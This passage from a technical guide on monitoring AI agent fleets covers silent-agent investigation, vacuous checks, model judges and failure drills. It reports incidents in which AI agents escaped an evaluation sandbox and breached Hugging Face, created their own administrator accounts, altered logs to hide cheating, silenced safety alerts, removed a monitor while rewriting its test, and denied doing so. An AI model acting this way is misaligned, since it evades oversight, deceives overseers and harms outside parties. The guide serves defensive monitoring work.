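| Schedule a payment that the bank can still cancel | Allow | Block new payments | Cancel scheduled payments that nobody has verified |
| Release a final payment or delete records | Allow only with a permit for that action | Block | Revoke credentials, and fence the agent before replacing it |
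| Move a robot or other machine | Continue the approved movement if local safety checks work | Move to a tested safe state | Stay there until a person takes over |

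## Finding out why an agent went silent

Leases and fences limit what a silent invoice agent can do next. Somebody still has to find out whether it is running and what it did before its permissions lapsed. The order of the work matters, because a hasty restart can erase the events the agent had stored. An investigator can proceed as follows:

1. Check whether other agents fell silent at the same time.
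2. Look for a leave record.
3. Consult sources that the agent doesn't control.
4. Revoke the agent's access if it may still be running.
5. Preserve its state.
6. Recover the events it had stored.
7. Revise the provisional verdict.
8. Close the case with a recorded cause.

If the agent can release payments and its lease is still valid, revoking that permission comes first.

### Shared silences and leave records

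The inventory lets the investigator sort the silent agents by collector, network switch, machine and software version. If 50 agents behind one switch stopped reporting within a minute of each other, one fault probably silenced most of them. Software version is easy to forget, but a faulty update can disable reporting in every agent that received it while the network works normally.

A leave record can close a case at once if no events are missing, but the investigator should check who wrote it. An exit recorded by the scheduler is better evidence than a sign-off from the agent, because an altered agent could sign off and keep working.

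### Evidence from outside the agent

| Source | What it can show | Why it may not settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler or supervising process | When the process ended, or that it still exists | It may have lost contact with the same machine |
| Model provider's request log | Calls to the model after the last heartbeat | A hung agent makes no calls, and other agents may share its key |
| Network log | Connections from the agent's machine | The machine may run other programs |
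| Credential log | Logins, and new keys or accounts | A replacement agent may use the same credentials |
| Bank's records | Payments | They don't show which documents the agent read |

The model provider's log is especially useful because an agent that relies on a remote model can't do much without calling it. To use the log, the operator must be able to match each call to an agent. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes this matching for alerts from the company's own monitor. Each alert leads to a request ID and a response ID, which the developer looks up in the application's records. An operator who hadn't saved those IDs would know that an agent had called the model but not which one.

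Credential logs can also reveal activity that nobody was looking for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company began investigating on 19 July after unusual identity-related calls inside its own research systems triggered an alert. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could then tell they were probably investigating the same incident.

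The same report shows why an agent's own records are weak evidence. Some of the models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. OpenAI also observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none of them changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

An independent log can fall silent too. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into several smaller ones and misconfigured one of them. The audit log for its API platform then lost events from every endpoint moved to that service, including records of new API keys. OpenAI had no alert for a drop in audit events, and a separate fault had disrupted its other alerting. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the problem, and deployed a fix within two and a half hours.

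During those months, the log could have shown no entry for a new key even if a silent agent had created one. Before treating a missing entry as evidence, an investigator should therefore confirm that the log recorded other activity of the same type in the same period, such as new keys created by staff. OpenAI now monitors the volume of each event type and suggests that affected customers also check their own identity and change-management logs.

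### How much one piece of evidence changes

Suppose the credential log shows that somebody used a silent agent's credentials after its last heartbeat. How much this should change the investigator's view depends on how common each cause of silence is. The invented figures below describe 1,000 silences that remain after the investigator has set aside agents with leave records.

| Cause | Silences | Chance of later credential use | Expected cases with credential use | Share of those cases |
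|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exited without a leave record | 600 | 1% | 6 | 6.1% |
| Crashed | 300 | 1% | 3 | 3.0% |
| Network or pipeline fault | 95 | 90% | 85.5 | 86.4% |
| Reporting disabled | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 99 | 100% |

The calculation applies Bayes' rule to counts. The investigator multiplies the number of silences from each cause by the chance that the cause produces the evidence, then divides each result by their sum. Before the investigator looks at the log, the chance that the agent is still running is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Finding credential use in the log raises that chance to 90 in 99, or about 91%, and raises the chance that somebody disabled the agent's reporting from 0.5% to about 4.5%.

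This affects whether to stop the agent. In the earlier example, stopping it costs $50 in staff time and a wrong payment costs $20,000. If there is a 10% chance that the agent is running, stopping it is justified only if a running agent has at least a 2.5% chance of making a wrong payment. If the chance that it is running is 91%, that threshold falls to about 0.28%.

Credential use doesn't help distinguish a network fault from disabled reporting, because it is equally likely under both. Network faults remain 19 times as common, so the investigator needs evidence that separates the two. Suppose the collector and network logs show no fault. Assume that such clean logs occur in 5% of network and pipeline faults, because the logs miss some, and in 95% of the other cases, whether or not somebody used the credentials. The 99 cases then shrink to about 17, divided as follows:

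- Network or pipeline fault: 85.5 × 0.05 = 4.275, or 25%.
- Reporting disabled: 4.5 × 0.95 = 4.275, or 25%.
- Exited or crashed: 9 × 0.95 = 8.55, or 50%.

The chance that the agent is running has fallen to 50%, but this is no reason to restore its access. If the agent has stopped, another program or person is using its credentials, and the investigator has to find out who. The chance that reporting was disabled has risen from remote to 25%.

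The results are sensitive to the 1% figure. If agents share an account, other agents will often use it after one of them stops. If the chance of such later use were 30%, seeing the credentials used would raise the chance that the silent agent is running only from 10% to 25%. Giving each agent its own new credentials every time it starts keeps the evidence useful.

If the credential log was working, an empty log suggests that the agent has stopped. Of the 901 silences without credential use, only about 1.1% involve an agent that is still running. That figure assumes that an agent with disabled reporting uses its usual credentials as often as a disconnected one does. The assumption may be wrong if someone disabled the reporting on purpose, because they may also have given the agent another means of access.

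The count of 5 agents with disabled reporting is also doubtful, since investigators may have blamed the network for cases they never solved. If the true numbers were 80 network faults and 20 cases of disabled reporting, the chance of disabled reporting given credential use would be 18%. The chance that the agent is running would still be 91%, so the operator can decide whether to revoke access before knowing the cause.

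### Revoking access and preserving evidence

Revoking an agent's credentials has little effect if the agent has made itself new ones. While responding to the July incident, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. In one evaluation run, agents had found signing-key material left over from earlier activity and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. The investigator should search for every key and account created with the silent agent's permissions, and replace any signing key it could have read.

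The investigator also has to check that a block worked. OpenAI's developer guide describes a field called `request_paused`, which shows that the company has registered a safety block. The field doesn't confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions. For an invoice agent, the investigator can look for requests that the payment tool rejected after the block and confirm that the bank received no new payments.

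Once the agent can no longer reach other systems, the investigator should copy its disk, settings and, if possible, memory before anyone restarts it. A scheduler that automatically replaces a failed machine may wipe the old one within minutes, so the operator can have the scheduler set the old machine aside whenever an agent with payment permissions goes silent without a leave record. OpenAI advises developers to keep the request and response IDs, tool calls and application records of a blocked workflow, and not to retry it automatically.

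Preserved files can matter for reasons nobody anticipated. The files that linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face came from an account the agents had used for storage. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the account's contents without keeping a copy, they would have lost that evidence.

### From recovered events to a final verdict

If the agent kept its unsent events, the monitor can replay them to fill the gaps. The investigator should still compare the events with the bank's records, since unbroken numbering doesn't prove that the agent reported honestly.

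Records rebuilt from other sources may lack the detail that a rule requires. When OpenAI restored its missing audit events, it could not recover who had performed each action. For some kinds of change, it could reconstruct only the latest update to each item. If the invoice operator rebuilt a payment record this way, the record might show the amount and supplier but not who approved the payment, so the verdict on the approval rule would remain unknown.

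Suppose the investigator has finished examining the ten agents that were silent at noon. The table shows the final verdicts on the payment rule for the hour before noon.

| Agents | Evidence | Recorded cause | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The scheduler logged normal exits, and every event arrived | Finished | Pass |
| 3 | The supervising process logged crashes, and the bank shows no payments | Crashed | Pass |
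| 2 | A switch had failed, and the agents sent their stored events after it recovered | Cut off by the network | Pass |
| 1 | The agent kept calling its model, its reporting code was missing, and the bank shows a payment that nobody approved | Reporting switched off | Violation |

The fleet's verdict for that hour therefore changes from unknown to violation. The passes for the crashed agents depend on the bank's complete list of payments, so they apply only to the payment rule. If one crashed agent's disk was unreadable, the verdict on the documents it opened stays unknown.

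The monitor should add the final verdict to the record and keep the earlier verdict of "unknown". That verdict was correct when the monitor recorded it, and anyone reviewing the decisions made then needs to see what the operator knew.

The closing entry should name the cause, the evidence for it and the person who decided. Staff should also be able to enter "cause not found". Without that option, they will tend to choose the most common cause, and the operator's figures for the next Bayesian calculation will overstate how often it occurs.

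### Agents that disabled their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents weakened its monitoring during ordinary coding work. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes both.

In one, a researcher asked an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol to search Slack, a workplace chat service, without posting any messages. When the monitor in its pipeline stalled, the agent at first concluded that the instruction didn't cover safety alerts, and its sub-agent warned against silencing them. The agent then changed its mind and had the sub-agent empty the alerts' recipient lists, which is why, as noted earlier, the monitor kept storing findings that nobody saw. In its report to the researcher, the agent mentioned only that it had sent no messages.

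In the other incident, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was adapting software to match a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it weakened that requirement to "as appropriate" to the reference code when it delegated the work. The resulting change removed the monitor and replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the alert incident to 3 October and the discovery of the removed monitor to 6 October.

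Zorz explains that in the cases mentioned earlier, where agents launched software with monitoring switched off, the agents themselves were still monitored but the software was not. Ghaffary (2026) notes in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected by the two coding incidents.

OpenAI says it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" for what the agents did, according to Zorz. The Korea Times reports that the company is trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. To test this, it plans to build paired evaluations, rerun the agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity. An investigator can therefore record "reporting switched off by the agent" as the cause of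 a silence even if the agent's reason is still unknown.

An ordinary silence check could have missed all of these cases. Where the alerts were suppressed, the monitor was still running, so its heartbeats would have looked normal. Where the monitor was removed, the software's test suite would still have passed because the agent had changed the test. The agents that launched unmonitored software were still reporting normally.

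The loss of monitoring therefore has to produce its own event, recorded where the agent can't change it. In the invoice fleet, the deployment system could write an entry whenever a change removes reporting code, empties a list of alert recipients or starts an instance without a monitor. Each entry should name whoever made the change, go to storage that agents can only add to, and trigger an alert to a person through a channel that agents can't configure. If somebody removed an agent's reporting code at 11:45, the investigator would find a record of the removal instead of having to infer it from credential use.

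OpenAI has updated Auto-Review, an AI reviewer that checks the actions of its internal coding agents, to block attempts to disable monitoring. The company already expected the reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures, so more specific instructions may not be enough. OpenAI also plans to require a documented safety case for monitoring each category of workload, and to automatically terminate workloads that don't meet this requirement. If agents can't alter the system that enforces it, this would be a stronger safeguard because it wouldn't depend on a reviewer recognising each attempt.

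### When the alert arrived and the work continued

The Hugging Face incident had a different weakness. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning for open ports in its research environment. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory, an internal server for software packages, to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

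The agents kept working, and their activity made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. A second alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs that the agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

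The agents involved in the June alert produced plenty of evidence, and the people who investigated the alert found the right evaluation. But no rule required them to stop it, and better silence detection would not have fixed that. Stopping that one run might not have prevented the July break-in, which involved later runs and a different vulnerability. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet recognise the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and a mandatory stop would have given them time to examine those messages before work resumed.

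Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had not activated its monitors for misaligned behaviour on the evaluations where the incident began. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its current monitors, they raised an alert at the point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Nobody has published an independent check of that result. Even if it is accurate, the earlier warning would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

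OpenAI's 30-minute rule, described earlier, now sets a deadline for responders to pause suspicious activity. The company is also building a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and defining who may pause work and who may approve restarting it. The invoice operator can likewise name one person who can suspend payments during an investigation and set a deadline after which the payment tool suspends them automatically.

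## Testing that the monitor notices silence

The heartbeats, alert rules and leases described so far can stop working, and a broken check often looks the same as one that has found no problem. An operator who has never seen the invoice monitor report a missing agent doesn't know whether it can. To find out, the operator has to silence agents on purpose and see whether the monitor reports them.

### Checks that examine nothing

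A vacuous check passes because it examined nothing, as the simple monitor did when it had no reports to read. The name comes from model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution of a model, such as a chip design, to see whether it obeys a rule. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) traces the idea to Beer and colleagues, who showed in 2001 that a rule can hold for the wrong reason. Suppose the rule is "whenever an agent requests a payment, a person reviews it". If a mistake in the model prevents agents from requesting payments, the rule holds, but the check hasn't tested whether a person would review a request.

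Kupferman and Vardi gave a more general definition in 2003, under which a pass is vacuous if some part of the rule makes no difference to the result. In the example, an engineer could replace "a person reviews it" with "nobody reviews it" and the rule would still hold. Commercial model checkers now routinely test for this after a rule passes.

Hand-written checks on AI agents rarely get the same scrutiny. Bhardwaj and colleagues study software in which an agent finishes a task only when a separate check, called a gate, accepts the result. They call a gate vacuous if it accepts missing or empty output. An agent could pass such a gate by deleting its work. In their own catalogue of 69 tasks, they found 47 vacuous gates, all in code that had passed review and shipped.

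One task asked an agent to repair a ledger that didn't balance. The gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both checks. The agent's instructions prohibited deleting rows, but no check enforced this. A reviewer reading the gate line by line would find nothing wrong, because both checks are correct.

Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, so it couldn't find a citation to any report missing from the list. When a document cited an invented case from an unlisted report, the gate found no citations, counted none as invalid, and passed the document. The invoice monitor would have the same flaw if it searched the payment log only for agents in its inventory, because a payment by an unregistered agent would never match.

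An empty result sometimes means failure rather than "unknown". Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that if an agent had to produce a file and the file is empty, the agent has failed the task. They reserve "unable to check" for faults in the gate's own files or in how somebody ran it. In the invoice fleet, an empty folder that the monitor can read is evidence that an agent missed its deadline for a report. If the monitor can't open the folder, it can't tell whether the agent met the deadline.

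Before Bhardwaj and colleagues made this distinction, 24 of their gates returned "unable to check" when an agent's output was empty or malformed. This excluded 84 of 233 planted defects from the gates' error rate, which looked better because the hardest cases were left out.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one agent system

In a June 2026 study, the source of several earlier examples, Wu recorded 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June in which part of a personal assistant system failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. The system had been running since March, with about 40 scheduled jobs and eight model providers. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 checks on its configuration and behaviour.

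| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system or another platform behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A messaging program split long messages at an undocumented length |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A function looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software hid an error or removed its cause | 5 | An alert said "HTTP 502" but not that a provider's quota had run out |
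| A language model turned an error into plausible text | 4 | Error messages became an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face |
| Somebody missed an operational step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | The daily analysis job never ran |

Wu reports silences lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Unit tests found almost none, partly because Wu chose only silent failures, and a failure that a test had caught would not have been silent.

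Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the recurrence routes in 13 of the incidents. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check the relevant aspect of the system. Planted tests also cover only what somebody thought to test, so an operator still needs somebody to read what the agents produce. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week for this.

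Several of the failures were in the monitoring itself:

- **Checks that ran no code.** The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a settings file, but 67 checks had it in a field with a different name. The program ran an empty string for each and recorded a pass. This went on for months, until Wu broke the system on purpose to test a new check and the check still passed.
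- **A summary that left out crashed checks.** A check could end in "pass", "fail" or "error". The summary counted only the failures, so when checks crashed, it reported that every rule held.
- **A job that never ran.** The missing scheduler entry described earlier stayed hidden partly because one program looked for only one of two possible warnings. Another reported success even when the scheduler had rejected a change.
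- **Diagnostic tools that returned nothing.** During the 60-day backup failure, investigators tested and rejected six explanations while the operating system was blocking their tools. The operating system's own log finally showed the refusals.
- **A dead watchdog.** A monitoring script crashed on a malformed character and stayed down for seven days because nothing was watching it.

These cases show that such failures happen, but not how common they are elsewhere. Wu studied one system on one computer for eight weeks. He and Anthropic's AI system Claude ran the assistant, classified the incidents and drafted the paper, and nobody independent checked their classifications. The 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive owner. Readers can check the counts and dates against the project's public records, but the judgement about what caused each silence is harder to verify.

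### Language models as monitors

Some operators have a language model read agents' logs and judge whether the agents followed the rules. If a log is empty, the model may still write a confident answer, whereas an ordinary program may return an empty result.

*Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in software that prepared agents' records for model judges. It copied each agent's messages but left out the tool calls. Many agents act through a tool call without writing a message, so 53 of the 60 steps in the test appeared blank. Two separately written checkers passed the files, which also matched their recorded hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, so an incomplete file can match.

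Five judges then said whether each step was an error, answering "yes", "no" or "cannot decide". Each judged every step twice. The table counts the blank steps that a judge called an error both times when it could see the agent's record only up to that step.

| Model | Flagged, of 26 blank steps that were errors | Flagged, of 27 blank steps that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |
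| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 19 | 17 |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged about four in five blank steps whether or not the agent had made an error. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered "cannot decide" at least once for every blank step, but the evaluation counted that answer as "no error". It flagged two of the 30 erroneous steps, then 20 after the researchers restored the tool calls. A monitor that treats "cannot decide" as "no problem" would have given false all-clears for most of those steps. The models ran with different prompts and settings, so the results can't be used to rank them.

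One explanation, from *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), is that a judge without the evidence it needs has to fall back on what it already assumes. Telling the judge not to do this may help only partly. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only an agent's goal and final answer had a false-alarm rate of 33%, even though it had been told that being unable to see the steps was no evidence of failure.

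Giving the model more records isn't a complete solution either. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports that a judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations when it had only the transcript, and the same 12 when it also had the full audit logs. The designers therefore use ordinary code for every criterion they can write as a rule, and a language model only for the rest.

The invoice operator can do the same. Before the model receives anything, ordinary code should compare the records with the inventory and the sequence numbers. If records are missing, the monitor can return "unknown" without calling the model. If a source is unreachable, the code should tell the model so instead of passing it an empty list. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which agents treated empty results as data, and in which an explicit error flag stopped them from inventing values.

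A claim that something didn't happen also needs evidence. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a scoring method for questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. An agent that answers "no" gets full credit only if it searched the places where the report should have been. A model monitor that reports "no unapproved payments" should likewise list the logs it searched and the period they cover.

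### When the model itself gives no answer

A model monitor can also fail to return a usable verdict. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), one model returned unreadable output for more than 20% of prompts, and some models returned correctly formatted answers with empty fields. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a judge that refused to score two of six safety questions. The researchers first published an average of the other four without disclosing the omission, then added the number of scored questions to each result.

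Evaluations differ in how they score unreadable verdicts. *SaaSBench* (2026) excludes them from the score, whereas *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts them as failures. If a monitor judges 100 agents, passes 90 and returns no readable verdict for the other ten, the first method gives a pass rate of 100% and the second gives 90%. The operator can keep the ten verdicts as "unknown" and report the pass rate as a range from 90% to 100%, as for silent agents.

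Even a good verdict has no effect if no alert depends on it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that wrote 125 notes about possible problems over 220 rounds of testing. No round failed, because the final decision depended only on whether the software hung or broke a fixed rule.

### Permission to answer "cannot be determined"

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested what makes a language model stop relying on bad data. The agents in the study read results from tools and were not monitors, but a model monitor reading the result of a log query is in a similar position.

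Their agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions. The researchers made the catalogue fail silently, for instance by ignoring one condition and returning a plausible but wrong number. Their system, SilentGuard, detects this by asking further questions whose answers must add up. For the invoice fleet, one such test would be:

unpaid invoices over $10,000 + unpaid invoices of $10,000 or less = all unpaid invoices

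Suppose there are 400 unpaid invoices, 60 of them over $10,000. A working database returns 60 for the invoices over $10,000, 340 for the rest and 400 for all of them. If the database ignores the condition on the amount, it returns 400 for all three queries, and the first two counts don't add up to the third.

Dip and colleagues compared several ways of using this test with seven openly available models. The percentages are for runs with a silent fault.

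| Response to a failed test | Average share of wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 74.0% | 32% to 87% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19% to 87% |
| Warn the agent and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% | 0% to 3.7% |

The warning alone changed little. The agents expressed less confidence, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but they usually gave the number anyway. Permission to abstain made the largest difference among the methods that left the decision to the model. A general prompt to be cautious, without test results, left 73.3% of answers wrong.

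Newer models still needed enforcement. When warned and allowed to abstain, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 2.3% of faulty runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 45.1%. When SilentGuard withheld the number, the rates were 0% and 1.4%.

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by withholding answers. Under faults, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. A separate test ran the software without a model on six kinds of fault designed later. In that test, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some faults leave the sums correct.

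An empty log is one fault that this test misses. If the database returns zero for every query, then 0 + 0 = 0 and the test passes. A monitor that uses this method therefore needs a separate check that the log contains records.

When the monitor is a model, these results suggest letting it answer "unknown" and having ordinary code withhold any pass based on incomplete evidence. The code check matters more because its effect depends less on the model.

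### Counting what each check examined

To expose vacuous checks, the monitor can record how many items each check examined and compare that number with a minimum:

- If any item breaks the rule, the verdict is a violation.
- If none does and the number examined reaches the minimum, the verdict is a pass.
- Otherwise the verdict is "unknown".

A minimum of one is too low for the invoice fleet, because the check would pass after examining one agent out of 200. For a rule about every agent, the minimum should be the number of agents in the inventory for that period. For a rule about payments, the monitor can use the number of payments in the bank's records. If those records show no payments either, the minimum is zero and an empty result can pass.

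Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed their ledger gate with a stricter check. The gate now confirms that every transaction on a list of the originals is still there, so it also catches an agent that deletes only some of them. They warn that a minimum that is too high will reject good work. A monitor with a fixed minimum of 50 payments an hour, for example, would return "unknown" every quiet Sunday.

The minimum has to come from a source that the agent doesn't control. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a second type of faulty check, which they call self-attested, where the thing being checked supplies the answer. If agent 47 reports both its payments and how many payments the monitor should expect, it can leave one out and lower the expected number to match.

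The monitor's summary should also count the checks that passed, failed, returned "unknown", crashed or never started, and these counts should add up to the number of checks the operator installed. Comparing the totals would have revealed the crashed checks in Wu's system. The summary would still have counted the 67 checks that ran no code as passes, but each would have reported that it examined zero items.

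### Planting known violations

An operator can also test a check by introducing a violation that it should catch. Wu now does this for every new check, then reverts the violation. Besides the 67 empty checks, these tests exposed some checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

In the invoice fleet, a test agent can report an unapproved payment to a supplier that doesn't exist. The report should start at the agent and pass through the usual collector. If the operator inserts it directly into the monitor's database, the test will succeed even when the collector is down. The monitor must not be able to recognise the payment as a test. A separate program can keep a list of planted events and later exclude them from the fleet's failure rate.

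Each test needs a deadline, and the operator should count a missing answer as a failure. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed one safeguard from their software to see whether its test would fail, the test never finished. Without a deadline, an operator could easily blame a hang like that on a slow computer.

A monitor that passes every test may still miss violations. If it catches 20 out of 20 planted violations, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 14% on the share it misses. That limit applies to real violations only if the planted ones resemble them, and they may not. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their gates, the gates accepted none of 209 planted defects. When they froze the gates and planted defects of a new kind, the gates accepted 23.3%. The operator should therefore keep adding new types of violation, preferably written by somebody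 who hasn't seen the checks.

How often the test runs also matters, because a check that breaks just after a daily test can stay broken for almost 24 hours before the next test exposes it.

Xia and colleagues' study shows why a second checker doesn't replace these tests. The two checkers were developed separately but from the same written plan. When the researchers planted a tool result that belonged to no tool call, both checkers accepted it. One also compared each file's hash with a hash it had just calculated from the same text, so the comparison could never fail.

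### Monitoring the monitor

If the monitor stops, it can't send an alert about its own failure. A common solution is to have the monitor evaluate a rule that is always true and send the resulting alert every minute to a service on separate machines. That service pages an engineer only if no alert has arrived for, say, five minutes. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

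The always-firing alert tests whether the monitor is running, evaluating rules and sending alerts, but not whether any other rule works. Wu's 67 empty checks could have kept passing while it fired, so the operator also needs to test with planted violations.

Wu did something similar for his watchdog. It now updates a file each time it runs, and an independent job raises an alarm if the file is too old. The watchdog also tries to report its own crashes, but that is less reliable. A quirk of the command shell had already disabled one such alarm.

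The outside service can also fail. The monitor can check that the service responds, but a problem with a shared network or password could still disable both. As a last check, the service can send a test page every Monday at 10 a.m. that the engineer has to acknowledge. If no page arrives, the engineer knows that paging has stopped working.

Alerts should also reach people by a route that doesn't depend on the monitored system. Three safeguards failed when the gateway that carried Wu's messages went down for nine hours (an outage his 13-hour minimum seems to exclude). A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A second program logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway had recovered. Alerts about the gateway now travel by a separate route. In the invoice fleet, alerts about the collector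 should not pass through the collector, and emergency pages should ignore quiet hours.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

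Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Neither Article 12 nor Article 15 specifies heartbeats, sequence numbers or what a monitor should conclude from a gap in the logs. A system could have the required logging function and still lose records in a faulty collector, so operators have to design that part of the test themselves.

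Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. Paying supplier invoices isn't on the Act's list, so the example fleet would normally fall outside these duties.

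### Drills for the invoice fleet

A drill tests the whole sequence, from the agent's silence through the verdict and the alert to the agent's permissions. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a similar test for diagnostic tools. Its benchmark injects faults into agents, their models, their tools and the connections between agents, then removes the labels before anyone tries to diagnose the faults. The invoice operator can likewise run the drill without telling the on-call engineer which fault to expect.

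The operator should write down the expected result before each drill and confirm that the fault really occurred. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a task whose log recorded that an agent had used all its attempts and failed, when in fact a missing setting had prevented the agent from starting. Similarly, if a drill's command to block an agent's network had no effect, the operator could mistake the absence of an alert for a fault in the monitor.

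When cutting an agent's network, the operator should block its route to the monitor but leave its route to the payment tool open. After its lease expires, the agent should attempt a payment to the test supplier. This tests the most dangerous case, in which an unobserved agent can still act. At first, the monitor should give this agent the same verdict as one the operator has killed.

The operator should run some drills at night or on weekends, when quiet-hours filters and smaller teams could delay a response. The operator should also repeat the drills after changing the monitor, the collector or the agents' reporting code.

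The table assumes an agent that can release payments, a heartbeat every 30 seconds, a 90-second timeout and a 90-second lease. The first row is a control to catch a monitor that always reports "unknown", which would do well in most of the other drills.

| Drill | Expected verdict | Expected alert | Expected permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Pass, dated to the last complete moment | None | No change |
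| Kill an agent during a task | Unknown after its last complete moment, until exit and payment records settle the matter | Page after the timeout | Lease expires; a replacement can pay only after the old agent is fenced |
| Cut an agent's route to the monitor | Unknown after its last complete moment, until its stored events arrive | Page after the timeout | Payment tool rejects the test payment once the lease expires |
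| Drop an agent's last event but deliver its heartbeats | Unknown from the next heartbeat, until the event arrives | Missing-event page after a short wait | Monitor stops renewing the lease |
| Remove an agent properly | Pass or violation once the leave record and all events arrive | None, unless its duties have no new owner | Payment tool rejects its old credentials immediately |
| Stop the collector | Unknown for every agent behind it | One page that names the collector and lists the agents | Payment leases expire; agents continue drafting and nobody restarts them |
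| Make the payment query return nothing while payments continue | Unknown, with zero records examined | Page to the team that maintains the monitor | Treated as a monitor outage: payments may continue for 15 minutes, then stop |
| Stop the monitor | No new verdict; after a restart, unknown until the missing events arrive | Page from the outside service | Payments may continue for 15 minutes, then stop |
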